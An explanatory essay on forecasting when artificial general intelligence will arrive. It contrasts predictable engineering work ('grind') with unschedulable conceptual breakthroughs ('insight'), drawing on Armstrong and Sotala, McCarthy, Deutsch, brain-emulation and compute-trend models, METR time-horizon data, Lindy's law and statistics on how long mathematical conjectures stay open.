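# Grind versus insight: whether AGI needs breakthroughs or incremental work

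## The distinction between grind and insight

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the 1950s. A timeline prediction gives a date for AGI, or a probability that it will arrive by a certain date. Grind and insight are two kinds of work that AGI might still need. Grind means applying work and resources to a problem with confidence that enough of them will solve it. Insight means a new, unexpected idea without which no amount of work will solve the problem. Anyone who predicts a date for AGI takes a position, often unstated, on which of the two is missing.

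The terms come from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Most of the paper concerns 95 timeline predictions, and the passage on grind and insight fills about a page. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), which they wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, defines the terms more clearly and adds in a footnote that the difference is one of degree. Hardly any large project is purely one or the other, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the remaining work depends on ideas that nobody has yet.

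### The argument

People can estimate how long grind will take. Armstrong and Sotala observe that project managers are often quite good at judging the length of a project, as long as they are not directly involved in it. Video games are a better example, because they require creative design, art, programming and rounds of play-testing. Studios announce release dates that are too optimistic but not absurd, because they know how long their earlier games took. The extreme case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The efforts of many engineers average out to a fairly regular exponential curve, even though no one can schedule a particular engineer's good idea.

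Nobody has a comparable method for predicting insight. The two papers' main example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859 (not 1885, as both papers have it). In 2012, the conjecture's age was weak evidence about when it would be proved. A problem that had resisted mathematicians for a century and a half was probably not about to be solved, but that still left a very wide range of possible dates. Armstrong and Sotala also mention P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is one it can also solve quickly. Mathematicians seldom predict when such problems will be solved. Armstrong and Sotala say that forecasts of insight need much larger error bars, not that they are impossible.

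A forecast of how long the grind will take can therefore predict when AGI will arrive only if AGI needs no new insights. Suppose a project consists of nine steps of ordinary engineering and one unsolved conceptual problem. A careful schedule for the nine steps gives the earliest date the project could finish, but the actual date also depends on when someone solves the conceptual problem.

Many forecasters never show that their own case meets this condition. Armstrong and Sotala describe a type of prediction they call "Moore's law hence AI", in which the forecaster picks some property of the brain, such as its operations per second or its number of synapses, and uses Moore's law to estimate the year in which computers will match it. Only the forecaster's opinion connects that amount of computing power with AGI. This type of prediction was common for a long time. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed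 past forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. The collection he studied held just three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computer power to an estimate of the brain's.

There is a tempting but mistaken conclusion to draw here, and both papers warn against it. If grind is easier to predict than insight, a reader might prefer forecasts that model grind, which tend to be the precise ones. But the precision holds only on the assumption that grind is enough. Written out, with *q* for the probability that it is:

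P(AGI by year *t*) = *q* × P(by *t*, if grind is enough) + (1 − *q*) × P(by *t*, if an insight is missing)

A forecaster might give only a 40% chance that grind is enough, but be 90% sure that, if it is, AGI will arrive between 2035 and 2045. The probability that AGI arrives in that window is then 36%, plus whatever share of the second term falls inside it. If the forecaster publishes the window without *q*, readers will mistake an estimate of how long the engineering would take for a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

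I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime cryptologist whom Muehlhauser quotes, is a real example. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. This guess was conditional on its being built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he explained that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, and a Newton's only a small percentage more. He thus treated everything after the lizard as a matter of spending. His guess was now 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to 1994, give or take ten years. His ranges were narrow, and they all passed without such a machine being built.

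Armstrong and Sotala argue that it is harder to predict the arrival of AGI than that of a mathematical proof. The Riemann hypothesis has a clear statement, so mathematicians always knew what they were looking for, whereas nobody can state or count the insights that AGI needs. They add that several different insights might each be enough to lead to AGI, which would make prediction easier because only the first of them would have to arrive.

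As an invented example, suppose one route to AGI has a 2% chance of success each year. The median wait is then 34 years, and the middle half of outcomes runs from 14 to 69 years. With five independent routes like this, any one of which would be enough, the median falls to about 7 years and the middle half runs from 3 to 14. If AGI needed all five to succeed, the median would be about 100 years. So the number of routes, and whether AGI needs one or all of them, can matter more than how hard any one of them is. Armstrong and Sotala say that assuming several routes requires good grounds, and they offer none. Routes that look separate may also share an obstacle, and then having five helps much less.

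### A case for grind and a case for insight

Both papers exempt whole brain emulation from their objections to grind forecasts. This is the proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a software model of it that behaves as the original would. A working emulation of a human brain would count as AGI, since it would perform as the human did. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out a roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation*. It looks like grind because, on their hypothesis, an emulator's builders need not understand how the brain produces intelligence. They need a database of the brain's low-level parts and connections, together with the local rules by which each part changes state. Similarly, a technician can copy a program from one machine to another without knowing what it computes. The goal is well defined, and extrapolations of existing scanning and computing technology seem to lead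 there. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that AI, by contrast, has no clear measure of how far away success is.

Anders Sandberg later turned the roadmap into a forecast. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) assumes that emulation arrives once three requirements are met: affordable computing power, a scanner good enough for a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Sandberg drew a date for each requirement at random from a distribution, repeated this 100,000 times, and got a 50% chance of emulation by 2064, with the middle half of the results between 2053 and 2080. These figures are conditional on emulation arriving at all.

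In his model, Sandberg assumed that scanning, which he regards as basically engineering, would take about ten years of serious work, with a standard deviation of ten years. For the neuroscience he set the standard deviation at 30 years, and he conceded that there is most likely no way to estimate progress on such an open-ended problem. Forecasters usually estimate how long a project will take by looking at similar ones, but here they won't know which projects were similar until it is too late to help. Neuroscience was the last requirement to be met in 35% of his main runs, and in 51% when he used a different set of data on computing costs. He says the model largely combines his own guesses. Even so, the one case that Armstrong and his co-authors found convincing includes a step that nobody can schedule. That bears out their footnote about degree and makes emulation a weaker example of grind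 than they suggest.

Both papers cite David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, for the opposite view. His essay appeared in the magazine *Aeon*, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) has an abridged version. Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object to any level of detail, and a brain is a physical object. Yet he thought the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was better placed to program an AGI than Alan Turing had been.

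Deutsch's explanation is that researchers misunderstood what they were building. He holds that the ability to create new explanations sets people apart, and that they do this by conjecture and criticism, as the philosopher Karl Popper described. In his view, a program that turns experiences and rewards into behaviour is fundamentally different, and improving it brings AGI no nearer. He thinks AGI therefore requires a philosophical account of how minds create explanations, which neither computer science nor neurophysiology will supply. If Deutsch is right, *q* is zero and all extrapolations of computing power are irrelevant.

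A reader's commentary on the discussion forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, immediately disputed Deutsch's claim of no progress. It cites probabilistic graphical models (a family of methods for reasoning under uncertainty that includes some neural networks) as an important advance. The disagreement is hard for an outsider to settle because it depends on whether such methods lead towards AGI at all, and under Deutsch's theory they do not. His essay is useful mainly because it shows that being sure grind will fail requires a theory of what intelligence is.

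### McCarthy's earlier version

The 2014 paper states that no known publication used its concept exactly. That may be true of the pair of terms, but John McCarthy had made half of the argument decades before. McCarthy helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which introduced the name "artificial intelligence". *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) told lay readers that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that therefore nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

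McCarthy had held this view since at least 1977, the date of the earliest source Muehlhauser found. In that article, McCarthy says that AI needs "conceptual breakthroughs", jokes that the recipe is "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", in that order, and estimates that it will take five to 500 years. The joke describes the problem fairly exactly. AGI needs both insight and a large engineering project, in unequal amounts, and nobody can schedule the engineering until the insight has been achieved. McCarthy gives the same estimate, five years or 500, in lecture slides from 2004 (McCarthy, 2004). He also says there that more of the same won't be enough, whether that means a thousandfold gain in computer speed, more hand-written facts in the knowledge base Cyc, or bigger neural networks.

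McCarthy asserted that AGI needs new ideas and that its arrival therefore can't be dated. Armstrong and Sotala added that grind is predictable, which gave them a test to apply to other people's forecasts. They left open whether AGI needs new ideas, but asked anyone who denies it to make the case.

### Speed, hardware and lateness

"Grind" and "insight" describe how predictable the work is, not how fast it goes. Sandberg's emulation forecast involves mostly grind, and its median date is fifty years after he made it. A well-funded engineering programme could also be grind and finish in three years.

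Both software and hardware can advance through grind or insight. McCarthy thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that people just didn't know how to program them, so for him the missing insight was in software. But he also described a minority of researchers who expected to reach human-level intelligence through grind in software, by writing large numbers of programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts. In hardware, Moore's law is the standard example of grind. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser reproduces that tasks such as translation might need a new type of computer, whose design would take "very penetrating insights". He expected the miniature components for it within a decade but could not say when the design would come.

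If AGI needs an insight, the range of dates when it might arrive is wider at both ends. The most common mistake is to conclude that it is far off. Deutsch, who thought the field had got nowhere, still found it plausible that "just a single idea stands between us and the breakthrough". He reasoned that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so whatever makes the difference must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA and cannot be all that complicated. Sandberg's model also allows for an early date. Runs in which neuroscience came last tended to produce emulation earlier than runs in which hardware did, partly because of the starting dates he had set. He warned that the breakthrough in a neuroscience-last run could come suddenly, long after society had written the field off. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the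 website If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of Leo Szilard, the first physicist to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly. He could see that the technology was possible and would matter, but he could not have said when it would arrive, and that uncertainty was not evidence that it was distant.

Armstrong and Sotala end their paper by calling for far more uncertainty in every timeline prediction, mainly because the expert predictions they collected disagreed so widely. McCarthy's range of five to 500 years is an example of such uncertainty from someone who believed that essential ideas were missing. It is very wide, and it starts early. Emulation would be one reason to move the end of the range closer, because it is mostly grind and would limit how long the lack of an idea about intelligence could delay AGI, provided that the neuroscience does not need a comparable idea of its own.

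## How well steady work can be forecast

Armstrong and Sotala assumed that people can forecast grind. They gave project managers, video-game studios and Moore's law as examples but tested none of them. Other researchers have measured the errors in such forecasts, for projects as small as a student's thesis and for long-term trends such as transistor prices.

### Projects

The evidence cited about managers is a psychology paper on the planning fallacy, people's habit of trusting an optimistic plan for their own project even though they know that most similar projects ran late. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. Four had not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate, and fewer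 than half met the date they gave on the assumption that everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

Students who predicted longer times still tended to take longer, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. But adding the usual delay to such estimates may not make them more accurate. The students' pessimistic dates removed most of the average optimism, yet they missed the actual date by about 23 days, no better than the students' best guesses.

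Outsiders were not more accurate either. In the paper's last study, 123 observers each predicted when another student would finish a computer assignment, and their typical error was no smaller than that of the students doing the work. The students were 1.3 days too optimistic on average, and the observers were 1.7 days too pessimistic. So the study supports the claim that people outside a project avoid the optimism, but not that they predict accurately, which is weaker than the claim Armstrong and Sotala attach to it. These observers were undergraduates, and experienced managers may well do better. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects took, but AGI has no set of similar projects to ask about.

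Large public works also overrun. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned, the average overrun across all the projects was 28%, and estimates had not improved in seventy years. The Sydney Opera House, which Buehler and colleagues say many people consider the worst planning disaster, opened ten years late and cost $102 million instead of $7 million. It cost more than fourteen times the forecast but took less than three times as long as forecast.

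### Technology trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well trends like Moore's law hold for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

This is a random walk with drift. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock stays in the price for good and later shocks pile on top of it. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last *m* yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error is

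*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/*m* comes from the forecaster's imperfect estimate of the drift, and the error this causes grows with every year of projection. The two terms are equal when τ equals *m*, so when a forecast covers more years than the past record, most of the error comes from the drift estimate.

Farmer and Lafond tested this by taking each year in their data and forecasting what came next using only the data up to that year. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts when it is extended to allow successive shocks to be correlated.

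Their estimates for three technologies show how far off the simple formula's forecast dates typically are. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year with fairly small shocks. With 37 yearly changes as data, the typical error in a ten-year forecast is a factor of 2.4, against an expected fall of nearly 150-fold. A forecaster would typically misjudge the date at which transistors reach a given price by a little under two years. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster but much more erratically, and the record is shorter, so the typical ten-year error is a factor of about 50, or nearly five years. Aluminium's cost fell by only about 2% a year, and the typical error in the date is roughly fifteen years, because a trend that slow takes many years to offset a shock. Correlated shocks make all these errors somewhat larger.

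*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares this method with Wright's law, which predicts a technology's cost from the total number of units produced so far. Wright's law uses more information about the technology but did only slightly better, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. Nuclear power and solar cells both came into practical use in the late 1950s. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in 1958 had no trend that would have told them apart. The results therefore show that an established trend tends to continue, but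 they don't help forecasters pick which new technologies will have one.

A trend might also fit the past by luck. Armstrong and colleagues propose a check for this, which they call counterfactual resiliency. The forecaster imagines a small change to history, in something the model ignores, and asks whether the model would still have held. They try it on the economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the timing of past revolutions, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next is due. If Europe had lacked large coal reserves, industry might have come much later, so the model rests on a hidden assumption that such accidents did not matter. Moore's law does better, because they could find no reliable way to break it in a world where technological civilisation endured, except perhaps by removing the free market. Many firms were working on many ways to improve chips, so losing any one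 would have mattered little. The check depends on the tester's sense of what could have happened, and Armstrong and colleagues use it to locate disagreements, not to rule models out.

### From computing power to a date

A forecaster in 1990, for example, could have estimated quite well when a computer of a given price would perform as many operations per second as a brain. But predicting AI from Moore's law also requires an unstated premise, that people who own such a computer will know how to make it generally intelligent.

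Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, made a serious attempt to forecast when AGI could be built. AI models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and Cotra assumed that enough training computation, used with broadly the existing methods, would produce AGI. She then had to estimate how much computation would be enough and when somebody could afford it.

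Scott Alexander describes Cotra's method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody knows how much computation AGI needs, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She then projected how fast spending on training would rise and how fast the price of computation would fall. She also allowed for algorithmic progress, which means better methods that get the same performance from less computation. The product of these is "effective compute", and her forecast has AGI arriving when effective compute reaches the requirement. Her median date was in the 2050s.

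Six years later Alexander judged most of the inputs good. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, so she roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. But she had put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, and the research group Epoch AI later measured it at about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at the expected rate and just under one year at the actual rate. Alexander puts the whole distance at around twelve factors of ten, so covering it at the slower rate would take about a decade longer.

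Cotra's figure came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow test but not for AGI. Later work showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

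This is the slope problem from Farmer and Lafond's formula. Hernandez and Brown had six models spanning seven years, and Cotra was projecting three decades ahead. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that her model treated key growth rates as fixed when they were uncertain. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as forecasters' median had become by 2026. People can measure and extrapolate each growth rate in the model, but errors in these rates, mostly in algorithmic progress, still moved the forecast by a decade or more.

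Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model gives 2030 instead of 2043 when run with Epoch AI's figures. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion. The match is weaker support than it sounds, because current opinion draws on the same trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander finds that no such shift had happened by February 2026. That supports Cotra's second premise so far, but only the arrival of AGI could confirm it.

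### The record of AGI dates

Most people who have given dates for AGI had no model like this. The collection behind the 2012 paper holds 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave timelines, and Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 placed AGI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had also clustered roughly 16 to 25 years ahead.

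Armstrong and Sotala had expected something like this, based on research on expertise. Experts judge well when they repeat a task, can break it into parts and soon learn whether they were right. Game studios get such feedback, but nobody who forecasts a date for AGI has ever seen AGI arrive, so nothing corrects a bad method. The thesis students show that feedback doesn't guarantee good forecasts, but without it forecasters don't notice even a consistent bias.

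The 95 predictions do not test the distinction between grind and insight, because the paper did not sort them by which one the predictors assumed. It groups people who extrapolated chip prices with people who went by feeling. We would expect the predictors to disagree widely if AGI needs an insight, but they may also disagree widely if it needs only grind and few of them measured anything.

The 1956 Dartmouth conference shows how easily people can mistake a problem that needs insight for one that needs only steady work. Its organisers proposed that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available, because the organisers were the leading experts, had broken the problem into parts and had solved problems that looked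 similar. They were wrong because they assumed that once they had captured part of a concept in a formal model, they could capture the rest in the same way.

In 1999, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who extrapolates from trends in computing, made many predictions about the world of 2009. Volunteers later judged 42% of them true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues call the results surprisingly good, though Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. His success suggests that trends help forecast specific technologies ten years ahead, but his date for AGI depends on the second premise as much as anyone's does.

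### Current trends and forecasts

The trend forecasters now cite most is the growth in AI models' time horizons, measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

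Growth in AI time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, is less steady than Moore's law. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, gives the recent pace as tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

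A forecaster must therefore choose which growth rate to use. Growing from 27 hours to 2,000, about one working year, takes 22 months at the current rate and 43 months at the historical one. The faster trend goes back only to 2024, so uncertainty about the growth rate dominates any projection of more than two or three years.

Recent forecasters mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He explains that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate between it and the slower one.

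| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

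Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that described a very fast path to superintelligence, overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

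Revising a forecast can also make it less accurate. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecast was much too low, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, although the comparison is loose because the tasks have changed.

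Forecasts of AGI itself still differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They had just read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and took from it an estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR's evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to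 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

The two groups answered different questions, and the panel answered months earlier. Even so, the gap between them is about as large as the standard deviation in the 2012 collection, and both groups could see the same rising curves.

### Where a trend ends

A curve of past progress does not show when it will flatten. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from Alexander's blog, lists people who wrongly expected a trend to level off, including energy forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to stall. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data and predicted a slowdown, but the next model did better than they predicted. Some trends do end. The airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine, each of which reached its limits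 before a better one replaced it, and stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation. An engineer and an economist could have predicted that by studying engines and budgets, but not from the curve alone. For trends that nobody understands, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that they tend to last about as long again as they already have.

The curve also does not show what level would amount to AGI. METR's trend covers tasks whose results a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up since 2024 in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR has begun to test models on some of these tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains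 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, who found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At the current pace, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress, if AI improves as fast on real work as it does on the benchmark. Naam finds that AI improved much more slowly on real work at OpenAI between June and October.

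## How well breakthroughs can be forecast

The best-known argument that nobody can forecast discoveries comes from Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow, because then we would already know it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of the wheel, whose invention nobody could predict in detail without describing a wheel and thereby inventing it.

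Popper's argument rules out forecasting the content of a discovery, but it leaves open whether people can forecast the date. An insurer can use past fires to estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone with no idea how to prove a conjecture can estimate when it will be proved from how long other conjectures took. The estimate is only good if those conjectures resemble this one and people keep finding proofs at about the same rate.

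### How long conjectures last

In 2014, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, listed mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia with the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them. It updated the list in 2020. Some conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would make conjectures look easier than they are, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator. This standard method in medical statistics counts each open conjecture as unsolved for as long as it has been tracked. Asya Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely.

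An exponential curve implies a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here the rate is ln 2 / 117, or about 0.6% a year, so a notable conjecture would have a 6% chance of being settled in any ten years. The 90% interval for the time to settle a new conjecture runs from about 9 to 506 years. Because the rate is constant, a conjecture that has stood for two centuries is as likely to be settled next year as one posed last week.

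These figures describe conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists several ways this could distort them. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the waits look too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would have the opposite effect. The far end of the curve is based on few cases. Nobody knows the combined effect, so the half-life might be far from the true value even though the curve fits.

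Bergal offers the data as a starting point for theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that these resemble mathematical ones. But the time a conjecture has been open is counted from when someone states it, and AGI's missing ideas have no such date. A forecaster can apply the 0.6% only by assuming that AGI is missing just one idea, and that this idea is about as hard as a famous conjecture.

### Lindy's law

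Lindy's law needs less information, because it uses only the time that people have already waited. If that time is *a* years, then

P(still waiting after *t* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The formula follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the whole wait. The fraction of the wait that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. At least *t* more years remain if that fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *t*), and the chance of this is also *a*/(*a* + *t*). This chance is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median remaining wait equals the time already waited. There is a 25% chance that the wait ends within *a*/3 years, and a 25% chance that it lasts more than 3*a* more years. The average remaining wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly.

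*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, applied the rule to AI. It responded to people who think AGI must be far away because large language models cannot become AGI. The transformer, the design behind these models, dates from 2017. Nine years had passed without another advance of that size, so the rule gave a median wait of nine more years and a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median was sixteen years and the 25% point about five. Many people who expect language models to be enough also expect AGI in about three to five years. Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm does not justify ignoring the possibility of AGI soon.

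This supports the earlier point that a missing insight widens the range of dates at both ends. The particular dates are much weaker, because the choice of past breakthrough fixes the answer. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes others that he could have used:

| Most recent advance of the required size | Years waited by 2026 | 25% chance within | Median wait | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
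| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The median runs from 2 years to 59, and the formula doesn't determine which row to use. Alexander chose his two rows based on what prominent sceptics believe. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. That is a fair way to answer those two people, but someone who thinks the missing idea is bigger than deep learning will get a later date. All the disagreement about AGI then becomes a disagreement about how big the missing idea is.

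Alexander also considers whether the easy ideas have already been found, which would make the next wait longer than the last. He replies that fields usually gain researchers as their problems get harder, and that the two effects roughly cancel. Since the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. He may be right, but this is a judgement about how the rate of discovery is changing, which does not follow from Lindy's law.

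Tom Davidson used a similar rule to forecast AGI itself in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, treating each year of research since 1956 as a failed attempt. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Many small insights

So far the calculations have assumed that one discovery is missing. If AGI needs many smaller ones, its date may be easier to forecast.

Suppose a project needs *k* new ideas, one after another, and expects to take *T* years in all. Each idea takes *T*/*k* years on average, and each wait is independent and follows an exponential distribution, as the waits for conjectures seem to. The standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so for each step it is also *T*/*k*. Variances of independent waits add up, which gives

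standard deviation of the total = √(*k* × (*T*/*k*)²) = *T*/√*k*

The standard deviation is therefore 1/√*k* of the expected time. If a project is expected to take 20 years and depends on one idea, the standard deviation is 20 years and the 90% interval is 1 to 60 years. If it depends on a hundred ideas, the standard deviation is 2 years and the interval is about 17 to 23 years. The second project looks like grind from outside, even though every step needs a new idea. This is probably much of why Moore's law was so regular.

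The result depends on the steps being similar in size. If one idea takes ten years on average and a hundred small ones together take another ten, the expected total is still 20 years, but the standard deviation is back up to about 10 years, nearly all of it from the one large step. So a long list of remaining problems makes a date predictable only if none of them is large.

Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that affect every step. If a forecaster expects each idea to take ten weeks and each takes twenty, the whole project takes twice as long as forecast, however many ideas it needs. Cotra made this kind of error about algorithmic progress.

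### The Riemann hypothesis

Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their main example of a problem whose solution date nobody could forecast. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude, the company's AI model.

At the start of that year the hypothesis was 167 years old. At about that age, the conjecture data and Lindy's law happen to give the same odds, a 0.6% chance of being solved within a year and a 6% chance within ten. People who followed AI expected a solution sooner than that, but not in 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026). The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance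 that anyone would solve another of these by the end of the year, and prediction markets also gave the hypothesis low odds.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that only days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 2035. It had still been in the 2040s in July. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, cautions that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the date they actually expected was probably somewhat earlier. He also reproduces an estimate from Claude, which put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. The rate of 0.6% a year in the conjecture data implies nearly the same chance, about 0.065% in 40 days.

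Recent evidence had not pointed clearly to a proof either. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's failed attempt, made public in August, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line. The attempt raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier, but a proof followed about three months later.

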